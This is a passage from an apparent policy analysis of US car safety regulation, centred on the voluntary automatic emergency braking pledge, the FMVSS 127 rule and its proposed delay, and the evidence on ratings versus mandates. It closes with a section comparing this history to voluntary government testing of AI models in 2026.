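The remaining benefit has taken much longer to arrive because people keep their cars for many years. IIHS's *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* reports that 47% of registered vehicles in 2014 were models that offered ESC as standard or optional equipment. The Highway Loss Data Institute predicted that this share would not reach 95% until 2032, two decades after the law began requiring ESC on every new car and 35 years after the first cars with ESC went on sale.

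## Automatic emergency braking

The ESC standard required little more than manufacturers were already doing. With automatic emergency braking (AEB), the government relied on a voluntary pledge for longer. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit AEB to nearly all their vehicles, and by 2026 they had done so. The federal standard issued in 2024 requires far better systems than the pledge did, but no car has to meet it yet.

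An AEB system uses a camera, radar or both to track what is ahead. It calculates the time left before impact by dividing the distance to an obstacle by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car travelling at 34 mph (50 feet per second) towards a stationary vehicle 100 feet away has two seconds. As the time runs down, the system warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't react, it brakes.

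### The first ratings

Carmakers sold AEB before anyone rated it. Volvo made a low-speed version standard on its XC60 SUV for the 2010 model year. In 2011 the Highway Loss Data Institute reported that XC60 owners made 27% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than owners of similar SUVs, though some of that difference may have come from how Volvo owners differ from other SUV owners.

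IIHS began rating these systems in September 2013. Its engineers drove each car at 12 and 25 mph towards an inflatable target that looked like the back of a car, and measured how much the car slowed before it hit. Of the first 74 models, seven earned the top rating of "superior" and six earned "advanced". Another 36 had no system or one that did not meet the institute's criteria. From 2014, a car needed at least a "basic" rating to win the institute's highest award, and it could earn that rating with a good enough warning system and no automatic braking.

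NHTSA had recommended forward collision warning since the 2011 model year. In November 2015 it announced that it would recommend automatic braking as well, starting with 2018 models. The braking tests were not very demanding. In one, a car approaching a stationary dummy vehicle at 25 mph had to slow by at least 9.8 mph.

### The 2016 commitment

Ten carmakers agreed in principle in September 2015 to make AEB standard. By March 2016, IIHS and NHTSA had persuaded 20 carmakers, which sold about 99% of the country's new cars and light trucks, to commit. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), each company promised to equip at least 95% of its vehicles rated up to 8,500 pounds by 2023, and the same share of those rated up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. The 2026 target added large vans and pickups such as the Ford F-250.

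The systems did not have to perform very well to qualify. A car passed if it slowed by at least 10 mph in one of the institute's two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A system could therefore pass by slowing the car from 12 to 2 mph in the first test and not braking at all in the second. Even a weak system is worth having, though, because a car that slows from 25 to 15 mph before impact loses 64% of its kinetic energy.

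Manufacturers also had to attest that their warnings met some of NHTSA's timing requirements. They reported their own progress to a public docket and, as with their earlier promise on side airbags, faced no legal penalty for falling short.

### The petition for a rule

In January 2016, two months before the 20 companies settled their terms, the safety campaigners Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Joan Claybrook petitioned NHTSA for a binding standard requiring automatic braking on all new cars and light trucks. They objected that the government was negotiating with the industry in private over something it could order, and that nobody could enforce the result.

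NHTSA turned them down in January 2017. It expected the pledge and its own ratings to bring AEB to nearly all new vehicles without a rule, and said it would monitor progress and regulate if necessary. In 2016, the agency had estimated that the pledge would make AEB standard three years sooner than rulemaking could.

Automatic emergency braking is the clearest case in the car safety record of a voluntary programme replacing a mandate. NHTSA cited the pledge as one of its reasons for not starting a rule. By contrast, when it declined to set a rollover standard in 1994, it had not yet published any rollover ratings.

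### What AEB prevents

AEB works well against rear-end crashes, which it was designed to prevent. IIHS researchers compared police-reported crashes in 22 states for vehicles with and without the technology. Vehicles with both a warning and automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead 50% less often, and such crashes with injuries fell by 56%. Vehicles with only a warning hit the vehicle ahead 27% less often, so the braking accounts for much of the benefit.

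In 2022, a larger study by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which NHTSA and carmakers pool their data, found that AEB cut these rear-end crashes by almost the same amount, 49%. A 2025 update found a reduction of 46% for 2015–17 models and 52% for 2021–23 models, so systems improved somewhat as they spread to cheaper cars. Many of the systems sold did better than the pledge required, so these figures probably overstate what a system that only met the pledge's minimum would achieve.

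Rear-end crashes are common but seldom fatal. Collisions with pedestrians are far more likely to be fatal, and the pledge did not cover them. IIHS found that AEB with pedestrian detection cut pedestrian crashes by about 27% overall, but found no benefit on dark roads without street lighting or on roads with a speed limit of 50 mph or more. About three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

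The other weakness is performance at high speed. In 2024 the motoring organisation AAA drove three older and three newer models at a stationary target. At up to 35 mph, the newer cars avoided every collision and the older ones about half. At 45 mph the newer cars avoided three collisions in four, and at 55 mph they hit the target every time. Six models are a small sample, but the result suggests that manufacturers had improved AEB well beyond the pledge without a mandate, and that the newer systems stopped preventing collisions at about the speeds where crashes become most dangerous.

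### The order from Congress and FMVSS 127

Congress eventually ordered a rule, as it had for rollovers in 2005 and rear visibility in 2008. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) traces the requirement to bills introduced in 2020 and 2021. Congress then put it in the infrastructure law of November 2021, which required the Department of Transportation to set minimum performance standards for crash-avoidance technology but let the department choose when they would apply.

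NHTSA proposed the standard in 2023. It argued that preventing more deaths and injuries depended mainly on how fast a car was still going at impact, and that detecting pedestrians in the dark was also very important. It believed its own 2020 tests had shown that the higher speeds were practicable. The proposal would have given manufacturers three years to meet most of the requirements and four for pedestrian detection in the dark. The final rule, FMVSS 127, issued in May 2024, gave them a little over five years to meet all the requirements.

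The rule differs from the pledge in almost every respect:

| | 2016 pledge | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | 20 manufacturers | All manufacturers |
| Share of vehicles | At least 95% of each company's | All, up to 10,000 pounds |
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in one test, at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid any contact at up to 62 mph; brake at up to 90 mph |
| Pedestrians | Nothing | Detect them in daylight and darkness; brake at up to 45 mph |
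| Checks | Manufacturers' own reports | Self-certification, with government tests of samples |
| If a company fails | Bad publicity | Recalls and fines |
| Deadline | 2023 for most vehicles, 2026 for the heaviest | September 2029; NHTSA has proposed September 2031 |

A car travelling at 62 mph has about six times the energy it has at 25 mph, and the rule requires it to avoid the vehicle ahead completely instead of just hitting it at a lower speed. In the fastest runs, a robot also presses the brake pedal, as in the updated rating tests. The rule therefore goes beyond the industry's existing practice, whereas NHTSA's rules on windscreens and ESC did little more than write existing practice into law.

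NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). It put the cost at about $23 per vehicle because it assumed that most cars already had the necessary sensors and would mainly need better software. If that is right, the pledge made the rule much cheaper by putting cameras and radar on nearly every car first. Manufacturers dispute the assumption and say many vehicles would need new hardware.

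### Why manufacturers objected

The manufacturers' main technical complaint was about having to avoid all contact at high speed. A car braking at 0.8 g, which is hard braking on a dry road, needs 26 feet to stop from 25 mph and 104 feet from 50 mph. To avoid a stationary vehicle, the system must start braking at least 0.7 seconds before the car would otherwise hit it at 25 mph, and at least 1.4 seconds before at 50 mph.

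A driver can also steer around an obstacle. In the ESC standard's driving test, a car at 50 mph has to move 6 feet sideways, about its own width, within 1.07 seconds. So at 50 mph the system has to brake while an alert driver could still swerve, and no sensor can detect whether the driver is about to. At 25 mph the system can wait to brake until it is too late to swerve.

This is why manufacturers warned that the rule would make cars brake unexpectedly and that vehicles behind might run into them. The danger is real, since hundreds of Nissan Rogue owners had already complained that their cars braked for no reason. NHTSA had partly anticipated the problem and included tests in which the car must not brake hard when there is nothing to hit.

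The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Toyota, Volkswagen and the small sports-car maker Scuderia Cameron Glickenhaus petitioned NHTSA to reconsider. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), published that November, clarified the requirements for warning sounds and lights and corrected an error in one pedestrian test. The agency rejected most of the other requests. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety.

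Consumer groups took the opposite view. In *NHTSA protects consumer safety, leaves strong automatic emergency braking rule intact*, Consumer Reports urged manufacturers to accept the rule and fit better systems. It had collected more than 24,000 signatures in favour of a strong standard.

On 17 January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the rule. Insurance Journal reports that the group wanted the court to overturn the rule and called it "practically impossible with available technology".

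President Trump took office three days later and froze pending regulations. NHTSA (2025) then delayed the effective date of the November amendments from 27 January to 20 March. In February the government asked the court to put the case on hold while it reviewed the rule, and the court agreed four days later. The case was still on hold in April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues, and the September 2029 deadline still stood.

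### The proposal to wait until 2031

In March 2026, well before it proposed a delay, the government told the court that it was preparing to give manufacturers two more years. The law firm Sidley noted that the government's regulatory agenda for the year included changes to both the deadline and the tests. Some members of Congress had tried to prevent this with a bill introduced in February. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026* (2026) would write into law a compliance date no later than 1 September 2029 and require AEB to respond in a wider range of situations.

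On 24 November 2026, NHTSA published its plan to delay the automatic emergency braking (AEB) mandate. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces only a proposal, although its title implies that the extension is final. The deadline would move from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031 for most manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers and companies that finish or modify vehicles. NHTSA would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add a procedure for checking that a car detects a fault in its AEB system and alerts the driver.

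The public has 60 days from publication in the Federal Register to comment, and the 2029 deadline remains the law until NHTSA issues a final rule. NHTSA may also change the requirements, since it has asked for evidence on whether they are practicable and on the risks of unexpected braking, which are the manufacturers' main complaints. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety responded that NHTSA should not weaken the requirements.

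NHTSA justified the delay with results from its ratings programme. Preliminary tests of 2025 models indicated that current systems could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". By contrast, rating tests in the 1980s and 1990s had supported a tougher standard by showing that cars could meet the injury limits at 35 mph.

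The results are weak evidence about what manufacturers could do by 2029, although they are relevant because the new rating tests and the rule use compatible procedures. NHTSA did not finalise the harder rating tests until December 2024, when many 2025 models were already on sale, and it later postponed its recommendations for pedestrian braking to the 2027 model year, so manufacturers had little reason to design their 2025 cars to pass. The announcement also doesn't include figures for how many cars failed or by how much, so it is hard to tell whether the cars that failed need a software update or new sensors.

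NHTSA also did not have to wait for cars that could already pass, as the Sixth Circuit held in the 1972 airbag case. A standard still has to be practicable, and NHTSA may sincerely doubt that compliance by 2029 is. But manufacturers decide how much to spend on improving AEB, and since early 2025 they have had good reason to think the government might relax the rule. That expectation may partly explain the slow progress.

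Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and law enforcement groups and insurers, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. It notes that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. But many of those systems were built to slow a car by 10 mph, not to avoid a crash at 62 mph, so this doesn't resolve the manufacturers' objection.

More convincingly, the group points out that the same department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking. This makes it harder to believe that the task is technically impossible. It doesn't prove that the rule is affordable, because driverless cars can carry far more expensive sensors than an ordinary family car.

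NHTSA's estimates give a rough idea of the harm the delay could cause. If the rule saves 360 lives a year once every car on the road complies, each year's new cars should save about that many over their lifetimes. Two model years without the rule would then mean about 720 more deaths and 48,000 more injuries. The true figures should be lower if manufacturers improve their systems anyway to earn better ratings, or if some comply early. They would also be lower if the manufacturers are right about unexpected braking, since crashes caused by the systems would offset some of the benefit.

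### Did the pledge gain time or lose it?

On 2 December 2026, eight days after NHTSA proposed the delay, IIHS announced that manufacturers had met the pledge's final goal. All 20 had reached the target for lighter vehicles several years earlier. Only five sell vehicles in the heavier class in the United States. Stellantis was the last of the five to finish, and it put AEB on every such vehicle it built in the year to the end of August 2026.

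The pledge's final goal was easier to meet than it sounds because it set no separate target for heavy vehicles. A company could equip 95% of its whole range and still leave AEB off many of its largest pickups. Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis equipped all of their heavy vehicles. IIHS still advises buyers to check that the vehicle they want has AEB, which would be unnecessary if the law required it.

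Still, this is the best result of any voluntary programme in the American record. In seven years AEB went from a minority of new light vehicles to nearly all of them, while no federal standard required it. In 2016 IIHS predicted that the pledge would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025, the earliest year NHTSA thought a rule could take effect.

The pledge was one of several causes. IIHS had been rating AEB since 2013 and kept tightening the conditions for its awards, NHTSA began recommending it on 2018 models, and cameras and radar became cheaper. Ratings also explain why many systems became much better than the pledge required. IIHS began testing pedestrian detection in 2019 and later added tests in the dark. In 2024 it replaced its original braking test with one that uses higher speeds and adds motorcycle and semitrailer targets. IIHS says manufacturers have responded well.

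Under the pledge, companies had to equip 95% of their lighter vehicles with automatic emergency braking in the production year that began in September 2022, seven years before the current legal deadline and nine before the proposed one. Neither figure is a fair estimate of the time gained, because that depends on when a rule would have arrived without the pledge, and NHTSA put off writing one partly because of the pledge.

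A better comparison assumes that NHTSA granted the petition in January 2017 instead of rejecting it. If the 2029 deadline holds, the actual rule will have taken seven years and ten months from Congress's order to the compliance date. At that pace, a rule begun in January 2017 would have required compliance by about November 2024. The pledge therefore brought basic AEB to nearly all new cars about two years sooner, less than the three years NHTSA had claimed.

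The campaigners can weigh those two years against a possible delay of nearly five years in getting a binding standard, from late 2024 to September 2029, or nearly seven if NHTSA's proposal goes through. But a rule written in 2017 would probably have been much weaker than FMVSS 127. Systems of that time often performed poorly at 25 mph, and NHTSA might well have set a minimum that most of them already met, as it had with ESC. Manufacturers might then have resisted any attempt to raise it, as they did with steering columns. The pledge probably did more good in low-speed rear-end crashes than an early rule would have. Pedestrians at night had less to gain, because the pledge required nothing for them and the rule that does will not apply until September 2029 at the earliest.

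## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has gone through ratings, a voluntary pledge, an order from Congress and a rule that no car yet has to meet. No other feature took quite that route. The table gives the main dates for eight features and tests. Its ratings column includes NHTSA's recommendations and the conditions for IIHS awards.

| Feature or test | First fitted voluntarily | First rating | Action by Congress | Federal rule | Full effect |
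|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety door latches | 1955–56 models | None | 1966: orders first standards | 1967 | 1968 |
| Impact-absorbing steering columns | 1967 models | None | 1966: orders first standards | 1967 | 1968 for cars, 1981 for light trucks |
| Airbags | 1972 models | 1979, as part of a crash test | 1991: requires airbags | 1970 and 1984, for automatic protection | 1998 models for cars, 1999 for light trucks |
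| Rollover resistance | Not a device | 2001 | 1991: orders NHTSA to consider a standard | Dropped in 1994 | Never |
| High-speed offset crash | Not a device | 1995 | 1996: tells NHTSA to work toward a standard | Dropped in 2005 | Never |
| Electronic stability control (ESC) | 1997 | After 2004 | 2005: orders a rollover rule | 2007 | 2012 models |
| Rear-view cameras | By 2010 | 2013 | 2008: orders a visibility rule | 2014 | 2018 |
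| AEB | By the 2010 models | 2013 | 2021: orders a rule | 2024 | 2029; NHTSA has proposed 2031 |

Manufacturers were already selling almost every device in the table when NHTSA first required it. The exception is the airbag, which appeared only after NHTSA's first automatic-protection rule.

Manufacturers therefore adopted most of these devices before a federal rule required them, as in Frazier's version of the popular story, but ratings played little part. Nobody rated door latches or steering columns, NHTSA recommended cameras only six months before it required them, and ESC spread to many new cars before any award promoted it. Only AEB clearly went from voluntary sales through years of ratings to a federal rule.

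### Four relations between ratings and rules

NHTSA's frontal and side ratings used stricter versions of tests already in federal standards, and the insurers' roof rating required more strength than the legal minimum. These ratings rewarded manufacturers for exceeding existing requirements. NHTSA later raised the speed of the mandatory frontal test to match the one used for the rating.

Rollover resistance, high-speed offset crashes and small overlap crashes are covered by ratings but have no matching federal rule, so they are the best evidence of what a rating can do alone. Nearly every vehicle eventually earned a good score in the insurers' offset test, but the effect of the rollover star ratings is hard to detect. One likely reason for the difference is that strengthening a cabin changes a vehicle less than making it wider or lower.

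A voluntary programme has clearly taken the place of a rule only once, when NHTSA refused to start work on an automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard in 2017. The agency relied on the manufacturers' pledge as well as its own ratings, so the ratings alone did not replace the rule. The camera recommendation also took the place of a missing rule, but only briefly.

For door latches, windscreens, steering columns, ESC and cameras, voluntary fitting came first and a rule followed. These cases best support voluntary work as a foundation for law. But they mostly concern engineering and sales, so their lessons do not automatically apply to public scores.

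### How much of the gain came from the rules?

NHTSA has tried to divide the credit. Its *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates the costs and benefits of safety equipment in cars and light trucks from 1968 to 2019. The costs cover the equipment and the extra fuel needed to carry it. The benefits include avoiding medical bills, lost work and property damage, plus a monetary value for longer and healthier lives.

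| 1968–2019, in 2019 dollars | Voluntary | Attributable to standards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | $464 billion (44%) | $586 billion (56%) | $1.05 trillion |
| Benefits | $6.4 trillion (37%) | $10.9 trillion (63%) | $17.3 trillion |
| Net benefits | $6.0 trillion (37%) | $10.3 trillion (63%) | $16.3 trillion |

On these figures, a dollar spent because of a standard bought about $19 of benefits, and a dollar spent voluntarily bought about $14.

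The voluntary share depends on how the researchers counted. They left out equipment that was standard on every 1965 model. They counted later equipment if NHTSA had proposed a rule that led to it, or had evaluated it and found it effective. They set the level of voluntary fitting at that of the last model year in production on the 1 September before NHTSA published its proposal, and held it there for later years.

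Suppose NHTSA published a proposal in October 2000. The baseline is the 2001 model year, which had begun that September. If 30% of 2001 models already met the eventual standard, Simons and colleagues treat 30% as voluntary in every later year. If 50% of 2002 models comply, they attribute the extra 20 percentage points to the standard. If all 2003 models comply, they attribute 70 points to it. They start counting at the proposal because manufacturers can infer from even a nonbinding proposal that a rule is probably coming.

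This method can give the standard too much credit, because it assumes that voluntary fitting would have stopped growing on the day of the proposal. For example, when NHTSA proposed its camera rule in December 2010, nearly 20% of new models had a camera, so this method would attribute about 80% of later cameras to the rule. But when NHTSA issued the rule in 2014, it forecast that without the rule, 59 to 73% of new vehicles would have cameras by 2018, which leaves 27 to 41% attributable to it.

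The result for ESC would change in the same direction. In 2007 NHTSA attributed 29% of future ESC installations to its rule, because manufacturers had already planned the other 71%. The newer method would use the 2007 model year as the baseline, so even if 40% of those models had ESC, the rule would account for 60%.

The method can also understate the effect of standards. Manufacturers may fit equipment before a formal proposal because they expect one, as some probably did with cameras after Congress ordered a rule in 2008. Simons and colleagues also note that they assumed voluntary equipment met the eventual standard unless NHTSA knew otherwise, so they may have counted some inferior early equipment as fully effective.

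The study also does not separate out the effect of ratings. If a manufacturer improved a car to earn a better score, the study could count the benefit as voluntary or attribute it to a standard, depending on when NHTSA proposed a related rule. It may not count some improvements at all, such as a cabin strengthened for an insurers' test with no federal equivalent. The study therefore gives a rough figure for what standards achieved, 63%, but the 37% is not an estimate of what ratings achieved.

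### Counting the lives

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* attributes the prevention of more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019, to the standards alone. However, the agency's own researchers attributed more than a third of the benefits to safety equipment fitted voluntarily.

Kahane, who had earlier put the total at 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012, illustrates the calculation with a hypothetical 1,000 unbelted drivers killed in frontal crashes between vehicles, all in cars with 1960 technology. An impact-absorbing steering column would have prevented 12.1% of the deaths, leaving 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts would have prevented 42% of those, leaving 510, and airbags 25.3% of those, leaving 381. Together the three devices would have saved 619 people. In practice, Kahane works backwards from the people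 who died in modern cars, calculating how many more would have died without each device.

The order of the steps affects how many lives each device gets credit for. Airbags get credit for 129 in this example because they come last. If they came first and had the same percentage effect, they would get credit for 253, and the total would still be 619.

A large part of the total also depends on laws that required people to use equipment they already had. In Kahane's estimates, seat belts account for 56% of the lives saved by vehicle technology in 2012. The number of lives saved each year more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, from 4,835 to about 11,300, mainly because states began requiring people to buckle up. That increase depended on belts already being in the cars, but neither the federal standards nor manufacturers' voluntary installation explains it.

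NHTSA is also assessing its own standards, and some economists reject the kind of evidence it relies on. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that police crash records cannot show what causes accidents, because they leave out trips without accidents. Drivers who feel safer may also take more risks. The two economists criticise comparisons between belted and unbelted people in the same car, since wearing a belt may change how the driver drives.

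The objection is more serious for some devices than for others. Probably few drivers in 1968 drove faster because their steering column would collapse in a crash, but a driver who knows the car has ESC might take a bend more quickly. The objection is unlikely to overturn the conclusion that safety equipment was worth its cost. The costs would exceed the benefits only if Simons and colleagues had overstated the benefits about 16-fold. Even without any value for life and health themselves, the economic benefits were $3.7 trillion, about three and a half times the costs.

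### Do ratings change what people buy and what manufacturers build?

A rating's effect on sales is hard to measure because a car that scores well may also be attractive in other ways. IIHS changes the requirements for its Top Safety Pick award almost every year, so a car can gain or lose the award without any change in its test results. *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) uses these changes to compare sales of vehicles with similar test results but different award status, based on new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019.

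The award raised demand for a model by about 11%, which would take a typical model's market share from 0.6% to roughly 0.66%. NHTSA's ratings had a similar effect in a smaller sample. Part of the increase probably comes from advertising by dealers and manufacturers in response to the award. A researcher at the insurers' data institute, quoted in FenderBender's *Study mandates impact pace of change for car safety* (2019), called ratings "an important marketing tool for carmakers".

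Duong and Scott's estimate of how much safer the award-winning vehicles are is less convincing. It implies that the award is associated with a 160% reduction in the risk of death, but no reduction can exceed 100%. The sales result does not depend on that estimate.

The evidence that manufacturers also changed their designs comes mainly from *Reducing informational asymmetry impacts choices and improves safety* (Sheehan-Connor, 2022). The study found that manufacturers built safer vehicles after IIHS began its crash tests, and that people bought more of the highly rated ones. It estimated the benefit at a minimum of $3,000 per vehicle and 1,650 fewer deaths a year.

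*Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014), an earlier version of this research, found that among vehicles designed before 1995, newer designs did no better in the insurers' frontal test than older ones. After the tests began that year, each new generation tended to do better, and driver deaths in head-on collisions followed the same pattern. Manufacturers could time a redesign to suit the tests, so the analysis used the date each model would normally have been due for a redesign. The trend accounted for a 10% fall in driver deaths in head-on collisions between 1991 and 2011, about a fifth of the total decline.

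An unusually large number of models had a major redesign in 1995, which the 2014 version takes as a sign that manufacturers were preparing for the tests. This is weaker evidence than the break in the trend, because many of those models were also adding passenger airbags at the time, while the trend analysis controlled for airbags. Still, the earlier version valued the improvement at just over $500 per vehicle and the published one at $3,000 or more, so the estimated benefit seems to depend heavily on the method.

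Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, found a problem with many earlier studies of ratings, including Teoh and Lund's on side crashes. Careful drivers tend to choose cars with a safety award, which makes the cars look safer than they are. To separate the driver's effect from the car's, Liu and colleagues compared vehicles on either side of a cut-off. In the insurers' side test, for example, a car whose side pillar stops 12.4 cm from the middle of the driver's seat is practically identical to one whose pillar stops at 12.5 cm, but the two can get different scores. If their death rates differ noticeably, the drivers are the likely reason. Using this method, they found that driving habits alone made drivers of award-winning cars about 22% less likely to die.

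The same study supports the idea that manufacturers design for the tests. Newer designs protected their drivers better than older ones, but the study found no further improvement after accounting for measurements from IIHS's front and side tests. This means either that manufacturers mainly improved what IIHS measured or that its tests covered most of what protects drivers.

A drawback of the cut-offs is that a manufacturer gets no public credit for going beyond the top grade. Liu and colleagues estimated that replacing the award with a continuous score would prevent 1,850 deaths a year, just by helping buyers choose better among existing cars. The estimate comes from a simulation that assumes people would use the finer score as readily as they use an award.

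A score that told buyers more about their own risk could also make the roads more dangerous. Current frontal ratings ignore a vehicle's weight, although heavier vehicles protect their own occupants better and endanger everyone else. Duong and Scott calculate that if a rating rewarded weight, buyers would respond to every 100-pound increase in the average vehicle by choosing one about 7 pounds heavier.

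IIHS's own paper, *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimates that improvements made in response to its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024, or about 1,860 a year, which is close to Sheehan-Connor's figure. The institute also reports a nearly 900-fold return on the $600 million that insurers contributed, but this leaves out what manufacturers and buyers paid for the safer cars.

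IIHS and NHTSA estimated lives saved in a similar way. IIHS estimated how many people would have died if the share of vehicles rated good had stayed where it was when each test began, and credited its tests with the difference. It reduced the overlap with federal rules by leaving out vehicles without ESC or side airbags once the relevant standards had appeared. But a car that a manufacturer improved before the standards appeared could count towards both totals, so adding them would count some lives twice.

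### Why NHTSA so often waited

The 1966 act let NHTSA require new technology without waiting for manufacturers to adopt it, but the agency largely stopped doing so. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) argues that the agency was adapting to courts and politicians, who resisted ambitious rules but accepted recalls, consumer information and voluntary agreements.

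NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978, including the *Chrysler* airbag case and one about antilock brakes. Some courts demanded real-world evidence that a requirement was feasible. But manufacturers could sue before anyone had to comply, so NHTSA could not collect that evidence by putting the rule into effect first. The *Chrysler* court was more lenient on this point than some others. Resources also mattered, because the agency found its early standards for individual parts laborious to defend and keep up to date.

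Recalls were much easier to defend. NHTSA only had to show that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of vehicles. It did not have to explain the cause or prove that anyone had crashed. Manufacturers recalled about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 and more than 39 million in 1976–80. In 1974, when Congress banned the unpopular ignition interlock, it also strengthened recalls by requiring free repairs and doubling the fines.

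Mashaw and Harfst doubt that recalls do much for safety, because defective vehicles cause few crashes. In a federal survey of 5,471 crashes, investigators blamed the vehicle's condition for only 130, and some of those involved poor maintenance. A better standard can protect people even when the driver is at fault, which a recall usually cannot do.

Politics kept rule-making slow after the 1970s. Mashaw and Harfst describe an "ice age" from about 1986 to 2002, when the White House delayed proposals, political appointees showed little enthusiasm for the agency's work, and Congressman John Dingell used his control of a key committee to block attempts to revive rule-making. The new rules that followed mostly required what manufacturers were already doing or copied foreign standards, so manufacturers had little reason to sue. But Mashaw and Harfst think that deferring to the industry's timetable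 may well have led to avoidable deaths, and they call the safety gains from the new rules modest, perhaps illusory.

That judgement seems to contradict NHTSA's 63% because the two rest on different assumptions. Mashaw and Harfst suspect manufacturers would have kept adding the equipment anyway, whereas Simons and colleagues, in the NHTSA study, assume they would have stopped. The NHTSA study also covers the early standards, which Mashaw and Harfst regard as far more ambitious than the later ones.

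The law professor Cary Coglianese told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the data did not support claims of a slowdown in rules and a surge in recalls. Mashaw and Harfst reply that statistics covering many agencies can miss what happened in one of them, and that what the rules require also matters. Cost figures from Simons and colleagues support them on the first slowdown. In 2019 dollars, the equipment attributable to standards cost $94 per average new car in 1968, $278 in 1974 and only $301 in 1985. Cost is an imperfect measure of how ambitious the standards were, since equipment gets cheaper as manufacturers learn to make it.

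Congress repeatedly intervened even though NHTSA already had the power to act. Mashaw and Harfst count eight statutes between 1991 and 2012 that ordered the agency to act, and the AEB order came later. In the table, Congress intervened on airbags, ESC, cameras and AEB. The orders were not equally necessary. NHTSA was already working to reduce rollovers before the 2005 law and finished the ESC rule early, but it had refused to begin an AEB rule until Congress required one.

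The wording of Congress's orders also seems to matter. NHTSA issued the rules Congress told it to issue, though sometimes years late. But when Congress told it to consider a rollover standard and to work toward an offset standard, the agency studied both and adopted neither. These are only a few cases, and Congress may give firm orders mainly when a rule already has strong support.

The AEB standard is an important exception to Mashaw and Harfst's description of modern rules, because it demands much more than manufacturers were already doing. It has also met the kind of resistance they would expect, with a lawsuit, a change of administration and a proposed delay. NHTSA may move further towards cooperation. Mobility Engineering Tech's *WCX* (2026) reports that the agency's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, is considering a return to negotiated rule-making, in which a small group of companies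 and other interested parties works out a rule together. Simshauser said he could not yet commit to it.

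## What the history implies for voluntary testing of AI models

No American agency has the power over AI models that the 1966 act gave the government over cars. The nearest equivalent to NHTSA's testing programme is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with their developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements that gave the department access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they did not cover other leading developers.

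According to the consultancy EY, the government announced agreements with several leading developers on 5 May 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the agreements are meant to test for national security risks before release, especially those from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

### The framework, the accord and the bills

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.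 Under section 3(c), nothing in these provisions authorises a compulsory licence or pre-clearance.

The administration finalised the framework by early August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, stresses that it invites developers to take part but does not require them to. Rozen (2026), in *US finalises voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reports that the official who announced it did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September.

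No federal law requires a developer to let anyone test a model before release, but the government has other powers and has used them. In June it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials then worked with the company on security before the models became available. OpenAI worked closely with the government before launching GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to a model later that month.

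On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord on voluntary safety standards, which include independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding". A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

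In early December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed that by the end of the month each would set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. They are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

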